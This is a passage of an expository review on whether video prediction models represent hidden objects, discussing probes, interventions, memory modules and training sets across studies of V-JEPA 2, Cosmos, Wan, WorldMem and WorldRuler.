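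Boredom can't explain the models' results, because their weights stay fixed during a test and so they don't get used to a repeated clip. Novelty is harder to rule out, because prediction error measures how much a clip departs from what the model learned to predict, and objects rarely vanish in ordinary footage. The IntPhys clips in which no ball goes behind the screen serve a similar purpose to the box placed to one side, since they show the same ending after a different beginning. They are good evidence that the beginning affects the model's predictions. They can't show whether the model predicted a ball in a particular place, but researchers can check the prediction itself for that, which they can't do with an infant.

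## What can be read from inside the models

Researchers can find out whether a model predicts a ball behind a screen by examining the features it predicts for the hidden space, or the network activity that produced them.

Researchers usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a model's internal activity. They run clips through the model, record its activity, and train the probe to distinguish, for example, boxes that contain a ball from empty ones. They then test the probe on new clips. If it succeeds, the information is decodable, meaning that the activity contains it in a form a simple classifier can read.

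A model's activity may carry information about a hidden object without the model using it. For example, the activity may differ between a box with an object inside and an empty one, but that difference may have no effect on the frames the model generates. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activity that carries it and see whether the output changes to match. A network has an internal world model only if its activity carries this information and it uses the information to produce its output.

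### Two versions of a hidden strip

Xie and Alanwar looked directly at what V-JEPA 2's predictor puts out for a hidden region. They used simple animations in which a ball rolls along a straight line at constant speed, with up to four rectangles moving about above it. The test has five steps:

1. They make two versions of each animation, identical up to a certain frame. After that frame, the ball keeps rolling in one version and is gone in the other. The two versions differ only inside the strip along the ball's path.
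2. They remove this strip from the encoder's input, starting at the frame where the versions part. The remaining input is the same for both, so only the earlier frames contain any sign of the ball.
3. The predictor fills in features for the missing strip. Its weights stay frozen, as do the encoder's.
4. The encoder processes both complete versions. This gives two sets of reference features for the strip, one with the ball and one without.
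5. They check which reference the prediction is closer to, at the spot where the ball should be. They repeat this for every two frames, or 0.27 seconds.

The main result is the percentage of 60 animations in which the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. A model without memory should score near zero, not 50%, because it would fill the gap with background.

This percentage doesn't show how close the prediction is to either version, so Xie and Alanwar also calculate a signed distance:

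*e* = ( ‖*z* − *a*‖₁ − ‖*z* − *p*‖₁ ) / ‖*p* − *a*‖₁

Here *z* is the prediction, *a* is the reference with the ball absent and *p* is the reference with the ball present. A prediction identical to *p* gives *e* = 1, one identical to *a* gives −1, and one equally far from both gives 0.

The controls rule out simpler explanations. Some animations never contain a ball, which measures any general tendency towards "present". In others, the ball leaves the picture just as the strip disappears. A model that represents a ball as present somewhere just because there was one earlier would fail this exit control. Xie and Alanwar also calculate the score a model would get by copying its last view of the strip.

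### How quickly the ball disappears

The table shows the percentage of predictions that were closer to the version with the ball. ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g are versions of V-JEPA 2, listed from smallest to largest.

| | Moving ball, first step | After 0.27 s | After 0.53 s | Stationary ball, average from 0.53 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 58 | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| ViT-H | 92 | 0 | 18 | 41 |
| ViT-g | 98 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
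| ViT-H, no ball ever shown | 30 | 0 | 2 | at most 7 |

ViT-H has the highest IntPhys score of the three, yet on this measure it falls from 92% to zero in a single step. The 92% is partly bias, since ViT-H scores 30% at that step when there was never a ball. It does better with a ball that has stopped moving, but still retains less than a model that copied the last view, which would score 97% to 98%.

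The test may be unfair to V-JEPA 2, because the model was trained with about 90% of the picture hidden and the test leaves most of it visible. So Xie and Alanwar ran a version closer to the training conditions. They masked a block in every frame, let the ball roll into it, and also hid 90% of the surroundings. ViT-H now kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, in at least 87% of animations at each step. The other two models still lost track of it almost immediately.

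One explanation is that the predictor fills a gap using what surrounds it at the same moment, and ViT-H uses earlier frames only when the surroundings are missing too. Consistent with this, when Xie and Alanwar let the ball reappear in the last four frames, the prediction changed only in the step just before its return, from 0% to 15%. A model that connected the ball's disappearance with its return should have placed a ball in between. But Xie and Alanwar did not isolate the cause, and a predictor they trained on animations using only whole-clip masks kept a moving ball for 1.6 seconds, so such masks evidently don't prevent a model from learning to do this.

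"Lost" is also too strong a word, because ViT-H's prediction still contained a trace of the ball when its score fell from 92% to zero. The value of *e* moved only from +0.014 to −0.030, compared with −0.094 without a ball. To measure the trace, Xie and Alanwar placed each prediction on a line from 0 (the version without the ball) to 1 (the version with it). After 0.53 seconds, the prediction for a moving ball was at 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there was never a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. After 2.93 seconds, it was still at 0.33. The exit control gave almost the same values as no ball at all, so the trace is specific to a ball in this place.

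A program that took the prediction at face value would usually treat the strip as empty. The 0.43 might be a probability, slightly less than even, that the ball is there, but nobody has checked this against a model whose correct probabilities are known.

### A full box with an empty prediction

Xie and Alanwar trained a linear probe on the encoder's features and tested it on animations in which an opaque box closes over a ball. The probe detected a visible ball every time, even a tiny one. It was also 91% to 100% accurate at telling whether a closed, moving box contained a ball, throughout the 3.5 seconds they tested.

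By contrast, when the box opened after about half a second, the output of ViT-H's predictor was closer to a box with a ball in only 5% of animations, and after two seconds in none. The encoder had been tested with a different measure, so Xie and Alanwar also applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output. The probe detected the ball in 2% of animations at half a second and in none later.

But a new probe trained on the predictor's output could distinguish these animations from the controls almost perfectly. The output therefore contained decodable information about what had gone into the box, but the model failed to use it properly and did not represent a ball inside the box.

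The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so any patch of the box can draw on the frames in which the ball was visible. The probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the encoder has a record of the ball that would remain once those frames had left the context window.

With film of real hands, the encoder itself is the weak point, because it gives even a perfect predictor little information about a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar added computer-drawn coins to open palms. A probe detected the coin from the hand's features with 75% to 89% accuracy while the palm was open, but with only 56% to 59% accuracy once the hand had closed, compared with 50% for guessing.

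### Predicting pixels and tokens instead

Xie and Alanwar adapted the test to two other kinds of model. VideoMAE fills in missing pixels. Its larger version reconstructed the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds and smaller balls hardly at all.

For Cosmos, the autoregressive model, Xie and Alanwar took the log probability of tokens that show a ball in the opened box and subtracted that of tokens that show an empty box. They then subtracted the same difference for a control. A positive result means the earlier frames made the ball more likely.

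When the box stayed in place, the result against the exit control was +20.7 nats after 1.07 seconds and +18.7 nats after 2.13 seconds. When the box moved, the results at the same times were −2.7 and −10.3 nats. Cosmos therefore predicted that the ball would be in the stationary box but made no such prediction for the moving one.

Without the exit control, this failure would have looked like a success, because the moving box scored +20.1 nats after 1.07 seconds when compared only with a box that had never contained a ball. Cosmos apparently predicted a ball somewhere in the scene but did not associate it with the box. Xie and Alanwar tested Cosmos on only 30 animations per condition, at a lower resolution than it was trained on, and they can't explain why the values for the moving box are negative.

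### What a little training adds

If V-JEPA 2's encoder has the information about a closed box, training the predictor alone might be enough for the model to use it. Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on animated boxes, with masks that hid the inside of each box after it opened. For a ball in a moving box, ViT-H's score rose from at most 5% to 100% at every delay up to 2.93 seconds. The score stayed at zero for boxes that had never held a ball and for balls that had left the picture.

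The test animations came from the same drawing program as the training ones, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. When Xie and Alanwar put footage of real places behind the box, the score was between 85% and 97%. In the earlier test with a rolling ball, the trained predictor kept predicting a ball in at least 65% of animations for 1.6 seconds, even when later frames showed an empty path. They therefore describe what it learned as a prior, an expectation that later evidence does little to revise.

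The training also raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys from 84.2% to 93.3%. The change in its predictions about boxes does not explain this gain, because similar training without the masks over the box raised the score to 94.3%, and the resulting models did not reliably predict that a ball would stay in a closed box.

Longer training on ordinary video had mixed effects. After 16,000 further steps with whole-clip masks, the kind used in V-JEPA 2's original training, ViT-L kept track of a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but did not reliably keep track of a stationary one. Adding masks that hide a region only from some moment onwards, along with a few animated boxes, led the model to keep track of the stationary ball to the end. However, it now tended to leave a moving ball where it had last been visible. That position was the closest match in 82% of animations after 0.8 seconds. This resembles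 the frozen scenes that generators produce.

How a model is trained on video affects which hidden objects it keeps track of, and predicting features doesn't always lead to the failure. But Xie and Alanwar changed several training details at once, so they can't tell which change was responsible. Garrido and colleagues had earlier found that the choice of masks made little difference to V-JEPA's scores on tests of intuitive physics. Both findings can be true if those scores are a poor measure of what the predictor keeps track of.

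A predictor trained on clips of real hands that either held a coin or had never held one learned to predict a coin in any hand that had once held one, including in every test clip where the coin had been taken away. Training the encoder as well, and adding clips of removed coins, fixed this. The final models gave the right answer in all eight held-out clips from the same collection, and in most or all of four clips of people who were not in the training footage. But their IntPhys scores fell to about 27% and 31%, well below chance, so the training had damaged something else.

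Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that, apart from the hands, their results come from one program that draws plain scenes with rigid boxes and balls moving at one speed. They did not run the two-version test on film of real occlusions, where the released predictors might do better or worse. They also did not test diffusion models or any model with a separate memory.

### Where in the network the information arises

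In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes at every layer of the V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 encoders to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys clips. In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, the probes were hardly better than guessing. Their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then declined after the middle layers. The rise occurred at much the same position in models of different sizes.

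The predictor receives only the encoder's final features, in which this information is somewhat weakened. That can't be the main reason it leaves boxes empty, because Xie and Alanwar's probe could read the contents of the box from the encoder's features nearly perfectly.

At the depth where accuracy rises, some parts of the transformer exchange information only between patches that are close together in space and time. Joseph and colleagues then suppressed short-range exchange across time, which cut accuracy on IntPhys from 78.3% to 51.9%, close to chance. Accuracy at classifying still photographs fell much less, from 33.7% to 30.3%. This is good evidence that comparing nearby moments helps produce the information the probe reads. But the probe again read only from the encoder, so the experiment can't show whether the predictor uses that information.

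They also tried to change the direction of motion that a probe reads from the encoder. Changing the activity along a single dimension left the direction more than 80 degrees from the target. They came within half a degree only by changing dozens of dimensions together. A network may therefore use information even if altering one component has no effect, because the rest of the information may still be in place.

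Joseph and colleagues think that the encoders lack anything like a physics engine, the part of a video game that stores each object's position and velocity and updates them by general rules. One of their reasons is that the activity that reveals a ball's direction hardly overlaps with the activity that reveals an impossible event. They argue that there should be more overlap if both judgements relied on the same set of physical variables.

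This argument is weaker than it looks, because a real physics engine could also store a ball's direction and a judgment that something impossible had happened in separate places. They are different quantities, even if the program calculates the second from the first. The high number of dimensions is better evidence against a compact record, but it doesn't rule out a record spread across many dimensions.

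A more basic problem with using such probes to study hidden objects is that the encoder receives the whole clip, including the moment when the screen drops and the ball is missing. A probe that detects the impossible event may be picking up a mismatch between the frames before and after the occlusion, which the network could register without ever representing the ball while it was hidden. Xie and Alanwar avoid this problem by removing the answer from the input.

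### Running a video generator backwards

Diffusion generators are harder to probe because they normally start from noise and produce their own clips. Researchers need to supply the clips themselves to compare a generator's activity on possible and impossible events. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) does this by running the generator in reverse.

Wan normally goes from noise to video in small steps. Esmati and colleagues begin with a real clip in compressed form and take the steps the other way:

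*z*(*t* − *h*) = *z*(*t*) − *h* · *v*(*z*(*t*), *t*)

Here *z*(*t*) is the partly noisy clip, *v* is the direction the network estimates and *h* is the step size. The clip starts at *t* = 1 and ends as noise at *t* = 0. An exact reversal would use the direction at the point the step leads to, which isn't known until after the step. With 100 small steps, the approximation is good enough that running the generator forwards again recovers the original video with only minor flaws.

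Linear probes trained on each layer's activity, averaged over all the patches, classified single clips from IntPhys and InfLevel as possible or impossible. Halfway between noise and video, probes on a version of Wan with 1.3 billion parameters were right 81.27% of the time on average, compared with 71.36% for probes on V-JEPA 2's ViT-L encoder. Probes on two other generators, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, also did better than those on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE.

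Probes trained on the compressed clips themselves scored 50%, which is chance. Esmati and colleagues conclude that the generator constructs the information instead of receiving it from the compression network. This is right if "information" means something a simple probe can read. But the compressed clip must still contain the vanished ball in some form, or the generator could not have reconstructed the video or detected anything wrong with it. The transformer compares the frames and turns the mismatch into something easy to read.

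As with the encoders, the network has all the frames when it makes this comparison. The 81% therefore measures how well the generator's activity reflects an impossible event in a finished clip, not whether the generator would have made the ball reappear if it had been making the clip itself. To establish that the models "know more than they show", as the paper's subtitle puts it, the probes and the generated videos would have to cover the same scenes.

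The ranking of models is also less certain than it appears. On the harder benchmark IntPhys 2, all the models Esmati and colleagues compared scored between about 55% and 68%, and the generators had no overall lead. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* reports yet another order, using a strict measure on which guessing would score about 17%. The table gives some of its results on IntPhys 2, in per cent.

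| | Linear probe on averaged activity | Probe that can relate patches over time |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video (diffusion) | 49.7 | 48.4 |
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 |

LTX-Video has the best result in the first column and the worst in the second. Esmati and colleagues used the simpler kind of probe, so the two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither column is obviously correct, because a simple probe can miss information that is spread over time, and a more powerful probe can compute part of the answer itself. The test set had only 51 scenes, and some results varied by more than ten points between runs.

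### Damaging one layer at a time

Esmati and colleagues also tested which parts of the generator matter for its output. They started from the noise they had recovered for a possible clip and generated the video again, adding random noise to the activity of one layer at every step. They then ran the intact generator in reverse on the resulting video and checked how much less possible their probes rated it.

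In Wan, damage to the early layers had the largest effect, peaking around layers 3 to 5 of 30, but probes decoded plausibility best at layer 22. In LTX-Video, damage to the early and late layers had more effect than damage to the middle ones, although probes worked best on a middle layer. The layer where information is easiest to decode is therefore a poor guide to where damage does the most harm.

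The experiment doesn't show that the early layers contain a representation of physics. All later layers depend on them, so random damage there could spoil textures, outlines and motion alike. The probe might rate a badly drawn ball as less possible for reasons unrelated to physics. It would help to know whether the damage affected the physical events more than it affected picture quality. Esmati and colleagues call their causal evidence partial, which seems fair.

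### Turning a rolling ball around

A more specific intervention would change one fact and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this with three large generators (Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0). The researchers used a physics simulator to make videos of rolling balls, collisions and balls in flight, which gave them exact values for speed, direction, momentum and gravity. They added noise to each compressed video, ran it through the generator once and trained probes to predict these values.

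The probes did best on the patches at and just around the ball, which were only 1% to 2% of the total. With moderate noise, the probes for Wan predicted the strength of gravity with an *R*² of 0.92 (1 would be perfect) from those patches, but only 0.13 from the average over the whole picture. Gravity can't be read from any single frame, because it appears only in how the ball's speed changes. The transformer must have combined several frames and placed the result at the ball's position.

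Kneifl and colleagues got these results by adding noise directly to the video. Esmati and colleagues had argued that physical information depends on following the generator's own path very closely, because their probes' scores fell from 82% to 57% when they reversed the process in 20 steps instead of 100. The success of the cruder method suggests that physical information in general doesn't depend on this, though the particular signal that separates possible from impossible clips may.

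The researchers also tested whether the patches at one moment contain information about another, using collisions that change each ball's speed. In Wan, probes could predict the later speed from patches before the impact with 80% of the accuracy they had on patches after it. They could predict the earlier speed from patches after the impact with 67% of the accuracy they had on patches before it. In Open-Sora, the figure for the earlier speed was only 10%. Patches before the impact can draw directly on the frames after it, so these results are not foresight and memory in the everyday sense.

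To test whether the generators use such information, Kneifl and colleagues chose starting noise from which a generator produced a ball rolling left. They then generated the clip again from the same noise, but in the early stages they pushed the generator's activity in the direction that their probe associated with rolling right. This reversed some of the balls in all three generators. Pushing the activity in the direction associated with rolling left reversed none, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this strength would reverse a ball. Specifying a ball that rolls right in the text prompt worked in 30% of cases for Wan, 4% for Open-Sora and 1.7% for CogVideoX. Changing the activity worked more often in all three.

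This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a generator uses information a probe can read, but it isn't certain that the researchers changed a representation of direction itself. The intervention worked only when they used a separate adjustment for every patch at every moment. A ball that rolls right ends up on the right of the picture, so the adjustments may have included roughly where the ball should appear in each frame. In that case, the generator would have been drawing the ball along a path it was given. A single adjustment applied to all the patches would have avoided this problem, but it did not work. The researchers also have not managed to steer speed or gravity.

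The researchers' evidence that the probes respond to motion and not just to appearance is stronger for Wan and CogVideoX than for Open-Sora. They changed the background, the viewpoint, the number of balls or the shape of the object, and used ten new videos to correct the scale of the old probes' predictions. With that correction, the probes still worked fairly well on Wan (median *R*² of 0.88) and CogVideoX (0.91), but less well on Open-Sora (0.30). Without it, many predictions were worse than guessing the average.

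Nothing in these videos goes behind a screen or into a box. The generators store information about a ball at the patches where the ball is, and it is unclear what happens to that information when something hides the ball. It might move to the patches that show the screen, just as V-JEPA 2's encoder stores the contents of a box at the patches of the box. Or the information might disappear, and the generator would have to recover the ball from earlier or later frames.

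An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would make two clips that differ only in whether a ball went behind the screen. While the ball is hidden, they would replace the model's activity at the screen's patches with its activity from the clip without a ball, then check whether the ball still comes out. This test would work poorly on a model that generates the whole clip at once, because the later frames could already contain a ball. With a model that generates frames in order, the researchers would also have to block access to the frames in which the ball was visible, or the model could use information from those frames instead. None of the studies described here has tried this with a hidden object.

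## Training for permanence and adding memory

Developers can try to add object permanence deliberately by training a model on scenes in which objects repeatedly disappear and return, giving it a memory of earlier parts of the video, or tracking the scene in a separate program. Each approach has improved results on some test, but most of the gains are for things that should look the same when they return. Success in a system trained or built to track hidden objects also isn't evidence that prediction alone would produce that ability.

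### Training on hidden objects

In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang and colleagues present WROP, a training set made with 150 small programs for the animation software Blender. Each program makes many versions of one scene. Ninety scenes are about permanence and 60 are about solidity, the principle that solid objects can't pass through each other. Each program made 10,000 clips for training, for a total of 1.5 million, and two more for a 300-question exam.

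A clip usually lasts five seconds. The model receives the first half and a text prompt, and has to generate the second half, where the important event happens. In the marked-boxes scene, two open boxes with different marks each contain a different object. The boxes close and cross over, and the first half ends while they are still shut. The model has to complete the exchange and reopen the boxes. If it puts each object where it was last visible, both objects end up in the wrong box.

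But a model could pass this test without following the boxes. The frames that show them open are still in its context window, so it can look up each mark and copy the object that was with it. Another scene rules out this shortcut with three identical cups on a turntable and a ball under the front one. The turntable rotates 180 degrees, and the model has to lift the cup that is now at the back, which it can tell from the others only by its movement.

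Zhang and colleagues trained Cosmos3-Nano on the clips, making one pass through the training set and leaving the model's architecture unchanged. The resulting model, PWM-WROP, has 16 billion parameters. In their published example of the turntable scene, PWM-WROP generates a video in which the correct cup is lifted, revealing the ball. In the video from Seedance 2.5, a commercial model, the front cup is lifted and the ball is there.

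### What the ratings measure

Twenty people compared PWM-WROP with 13 other models. They watched two anonymous continuations of the same clip and chose the better one, or called them about equal. Their choice had to take into account how well the video fitted the text, how natural the motion was, and whether objects vanished, multiplied, changed or passed through barriers.

Zhang and colleagues converted 361 of these judgments into Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the expected share of comparisons that the first one wins is

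1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

PWM-WROP's rating was 1679.5. Two commercial systems, Wan 3.0 Prime and MiniMax H3, tied for first place at 1723.6, so raters should prefer either one to PWM-WROP about 56% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The best of the other models that directly continue a clip was Grok Imagine at 1457.0, which PWM-WROP should beat in about 78% of comparisons. PWM-WROP's video was only 320 by 192 pixels, much smaller than its rivals', so raters probably did not choose it for its image quality.

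But these ratings compare the models with each other and don't measure how often each one is right. If every model put the objects in the wrong boxes, raters could still prefer the smoothest video. A model could therefore earn a rating of 1679.5 while getting nearly all the questions wrong, as long as most rivals did worse. Seven of the 14 models were also at a disadvantage because they are editing systems, which repaint the input clip frame by frame and so can't show anything that happens after it ends.

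The ratings also can't show how much the training helped, because the comparison did not include the untrained Cosmos3-Nano. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in architecture may explain part of PWM-WROP's lead over the other continuation models.

The table shows how PWM-WROP ranked among the 14 models in each family of scenes.

| Family | Scenes | PWM-WROP's rank | Top-ranked model |
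|---|---|---|---|
| Moving object passes behind something | 26 | 3 | Seedance 2.5 |
| Screen or cover hides objects at rest | 29 | 1 | PWM-WROP |
| Container hides an object | 35 | 3 | Wan 3.0 Prime |
| Barrier stops an object or lets it through | 20 | 5 | Seedance 2.5 |
| Object loses its support | 21 | 2 | MiniMax H3 |
| Objects collide | 19 | 8 | MiniMax H3 |

PWM-WROP's only first place was for objects at rest, where the correct answer is usually the same as the last clear view. It did nearly as well with containers, which is better evidence of tracking because containers often move. The ranks for solidity are very uncertain, because each model was in only about five or six comparisons per family.

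The test uses the same 150 programs as the training set, and PWM-WROP was the only model trained on them. The paper says in one place that object counts, paths and timing vary between clips from the same program, but in another that the random seed changes only colours, materials and lighting. If the second description is right, PWM-WROP was trained on thousands of near copies of each test clip. Zhang and colleagues report no test on real footage or on scenes from other programs.

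Such a test would matter because a model can learn the wrong rule from this kind of training. Xie and Alanwar's predictor, for example, learned to put a coin in any hand that had once held one.

### Retrieving earlier frames

Training on hidden objects doesn't extend a model's context window, so developers have to add some kind of memory to keep information for longer. Suppose a candle is 10 cm tall and burns down by 1 cm a minute, and the camera turns away from it for three minutes. When the camera turns back, the candle should be 7 cm tall and still burning. Whether a model can show this depends on what its memory stores.

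*Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN* already proposed a memory module for a game simulator in 2020. The module was meant to keep buildings and streets looking the same when a player returned, by storing the static parts of the scene.

Xiao, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *WORLDMEM*, describe a system that retrieves old frames, which they tested mainly on the game Minecraft. It saves each frame in compressed form, together with the time and the camera's position and direction. Before generating new frames, it gives every saved frame a score:

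α = *w*ₒ · *o* − *w*ₜ · *d*

Here *o* is how much the saved view overlaps with the current one, *d* is the time between them, and the two weights set the importance of each. The system takes the frame with the highest score, discards others that are very similar to it, and repeats until it has enough frames. The video model can then use the chosen frames, along with how far away and how long ago each was recorded.

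The researchers compared the generated frames with the real game using PSNR, a measure of how closely two pictures match pixel by pixel. Beyond the context window, memory raised PSNR from 17.32 to 23.98. PSNR is logarithmic, so this gain means the squared error fell by a factor of roughly 4.6. Retrieving frames at random gave only 18.32.

For the candle, this memory would return a picture of it at 10 cm, along with the picture's age, three minutes. A model that had learned how fast candles burn could then draw it at 7 cm. Xiao and colleagues show clips from one game in which wheat has grown, or a lamp has melted the snow around it, by the time the player looks back. The clips were selected, but they show that retrieval doesn't have to freeze a scene. However, the model needs the picture's age. The memory bank in *Memorizon* (2026) stores each frame's camera position but leaves out its age,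 so the bank alone can't show whether the candle has been burning for three seconds or three minutes.

Some models seem to look up old frames even without a special retrieval system. *WorldKV* (2026) measured which parts of its history a model used as the camera turned away and came back. When the camera returned, attention moved to the early segments that showed the same view. We would expect this if the model restored the scene from old frames rather than from a running record of it.

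### Does the model use what it retrieves?

Better picture quality doesn't prove that a model recalled the right scene. In *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested for recall by replacing the retrieved memory with a different one and changing nothing else. They ran 1,000 Minecraft cases on Xiao and colleagues' system. The percentages in the table are shares of the benefit that the correct memory gave over a memory filled with zeros.

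| Memory supplied | PSNR | Share of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct memory | 21.4 | 100% |
| Another place on the same journey | 20.9 | 94.1% |
| Average of the memories from the same scene | 17.8 | 62.3% |
| Another journey through a different landscape | 16.0 | 43.7% |

A memory of the wrong place was almost as good as a memory of the right one if it came from the same journey. It would have shown similar ground, plants and light, which fill most of the picture. A missing lamp might change only a few pixels, so PSNR is a poor measure of whether a particular object came back.

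The percentages also make wrong memories look more useful than they probably are. The figures imply that the model scored only about 12 with a memory full of zeros, far below the 17.32 that Xiao and colleagues reported for a model without memory. The zeros may have lowered the score because the model had never received such input. Compared with 17.32, the memory from a different landscape would lower the score, while the one from the same journey would still provide nearly 90% of the benefit. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different test cases.

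It is also surprising that memory from the wrong place did so well when Xiao and colleagues gained so little from retrieving random frames. This may be because Tiwari and colleagues changed only one use of memory and left the earlier ones intact, while errors from random retrieval can build up.

When they added a small memory to V-JEPA 2, having the right memory mattered even less. The correct memory reduced the error on returning to a place from 0.1312 to 0.0442, and a wrong memory reduced it to 0.0455. In similar experiments with another model, DINO-WM, an average of memories from the training data worked as well as the correct one on two of three datasets. Further tests on one of those datasets suggest that any typical memory can help by bringing the model's activity closer to what it received in training.

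The method can detect a model that needs the right memory. SAM 2, which outlines a chosen object in existing video, scored 0.459 on average when an object came back into view, but 0.000 when it was given the memory of a different object. Memory can therefore be specific to an object, but researchers have to test for this rather than infer it from better pictures. *Memory Tax* (2026) suggests that extra memory operations can introduce losses that offset their benefits.

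### Storing a map of the room

A system can also save the shape of the scene instead of pictures of it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory*, divide space into small cubes and record how far each cube is from the nearest surface. When a new frame provides another estimate *d*, the system updates the recorded distance *D* with a weighted average:

*D*′ = (*W* · *D* + *w* · *d*) / (*W* + *w*)

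*W* is the total weight of the earlier estimates and *w* is the weight of the new one, typically 1. A wall produces nearly the same estimate every time, so its position becomes more certain. A walking cat produces inconsistent estimates, and the system filters it out. To generate the next frames, the system draws the map from the new camera position and gives the drawing to the video model as a guide. The last five frames show motion, and a few older frames preserve details too fine for the map.

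When the camera returned to an earlier view, this system had a PSNR of 19.10, compared with 12.16 for the best of three other systems. People also rated it higher for consistency and plausible motion. The systems differ in more than memory, so the map may not account for the whole gain.

The map would keep the candle at 10 cm, because the system can't update that part of the map without new frames of the candle, and there are none while the camera is turned away. The old height would still have a strong influence when the camera turns back. If 50 frames recorded the candle before the camera turned away, the first new frame would count for only one part in 51. The flame may be missing from the map because it flickers, though an older frame could restore it.

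Wu and colleagues designed the map to contain only the static parts of the scene. A cat that leaves the picture soon drops out of the last five frames, and the map can't be the reason if it later reappears in the right place, because the map doesn't include moving objects.

A model can also combine a map with saved frames. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes how VMem uses small patches of surface as an index to find old frames that show the same part of a scene. In STEVO-Bench, processes in VMem's videos stalled while they were hidden.

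### Carrying a running summary

A state-space model doesn't go back to old frames. It carries a summary of fixed size and updates it with each new frame:

*h*ₜ = *A* · *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* · *x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the new frame and *h*ₜ is the summary. The matrix *A* determines what happens to the old summary, and *B* determines what the new frame adds. Ryan Po and colleagues used this approach in *Long-Context State-Space Video World Models* (2025). Their model scans the video in blocks, according to *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), so it can keep information from a long video without comparing every frame with every other. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) treats this as a different kind of memory from a bank of saved frames like WorldMem's.

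The difficulty is keeping information for long enough. If *A* reduces part of the summary by 1% per frame, less than a millionth of it is left after a minute, or 1,440 frames. At 0.01% per frame, about 87% is left. A fixed-size summary also can't hold every detail of a world that keeps growing.

However, a summary can change while the camera is turned away. The model could store the candle's height in the summary and subtract 1/1,440 cm each frame, reaching 7 cm by the time the camera returns. This would be close to the belief state of an ideal observer. But the same equation can also keep the height at 10 cm or let the stored value fade, and what the model learns depends on its training. Wu and colleagues, including Po, note that state-space and similar models often perform worse than standard diffusion transformers.

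### Simulating what is out of view

*WorldRuler* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier frames don't always contain enough information to work out the current state of something hidden. It mentions LiveWorld, a 2026 system that models moving objects outside the current view. Such a system could simulate the burning candle separately, take the rest of the room from a static record, and combine the two when the camera returned. The candle would then be 7 cm tall if the system had recognised that it changes, which is harder with a slowly burning candle than with a running cat.

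WorldRuler stores the state of its world in a program instead. The program has an entry for each object and a list of rules, for example that a certain switch opens a certain gate. When the player presses the switch, the program changes the gate's entry to "open", even if the gate is out of view. The gate should then already be open when the player first sees it.

The program still has to get the video generator to draw an open gate. While the generator removes noise from the part of the picture that contains the gate, a linear probe estimates how open the gate currently looks. A trained module compares this estimate, *ŝ*, with the program's value, *s*\*, and changes the generator's features *a* to

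*a*′ = *a* + *B* · (*s*\* − *ŝ*) + *c*

The researchers choose *B* so that the probe reads *s*\*. The module learns the extra term *c*, which adjusts the gate's appearance and motion without changing the probe's reading. Kneifl and colleagues reversed a rolling ball in a similar way, but here a program determines the change. As in that experiment, a correct probe reading doesn't guarantee a correct picture.

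On simulated indoor scenes, WorldRuler had an average rule success rate of 64.99%, compared with 33.75% for MiniMax H3, the generator it builds on. The average covers five checks. One tests only whether the right objects appear, and WorldRuler passed it 98.61% of the time. The required change appeared in 58.47% of cases and lasted long enough in 50.83%.

The most relevant figure for hidden objects is much lower. When a rule changed an object out of view, the object looked right when it first appeared and for a short time afterwards in only 29.69% of cases, or 12.90% without the module that corrects the generator. An AI model judged the videos and counted uncertain cases as failures, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. The program probably had the right state in many of the failed cases. If so, remembering the gate is only part of the problem, because the generator also has to draw it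 correctly.

On WorldRuler's test, MiniMax H3 produced the required change in only 17.79% of cases on its own, although it tied for first place in Zhang and colleagues' ratings. The two tests differ greatly, since WorldRuler's includes rules that don't hold in the real world. Still, the contrast shows that a high preference rating is a poor guide to a model's success rate on a harder task.

The program can handle changes that take time, so it could store a height of 7 cm for the candle. But a person or a language model would first have to write a rule that lit candles get shorter.

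### Taught, built in or learned from prediction

These approaches differ in where persistence comes from, so their successes support different conclusions. Zhang and colleagues did not program any rule about hidden objects into PWM-WROP, which learned by predicting the second half of each clip from the first. If it also tracked objects in new kinds of scene, that would show that video prediction can teach permanence when predicting the footage requires it. The same applies to the container training that led V-JEPA 2's predictor to predict that a ball in a box stays there.

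It would not support OpenAI's stronger claim that object permanence comes from scale alone. People chose the 150 scenes knowing what they wanted the model to learn, and put the important event where the model had to predict it. Ordinary footage also contains hidden objects, but remembering them improves a model's predictions far less often.

With saved frames and maps, the designers also decide what the system stores and when it retrieves it. The network learns how to use what it receives. Designers specify the most in WorldRuler, whose program stores and updates the hidden state. If someone changes the gate's entry to "closed", the gate should appear closed. Researchers still lack this kind of causal evidence for hidden objects in ordinary video models. But Zhai and colleagues built the system to work this way, so the result would not show what prediction would have produced.

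Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026) propose in *WorldFoundry* that a state counts as persistent only if new observations update it and actions leave a trace in it that affects later predictions. They stress that a convincing picture is not evidence of such a state. Their definition applies to many of these designs and is a sensible test of persistence, but it doesn't distinguish a state the network developed by itself from one its designers gave it.

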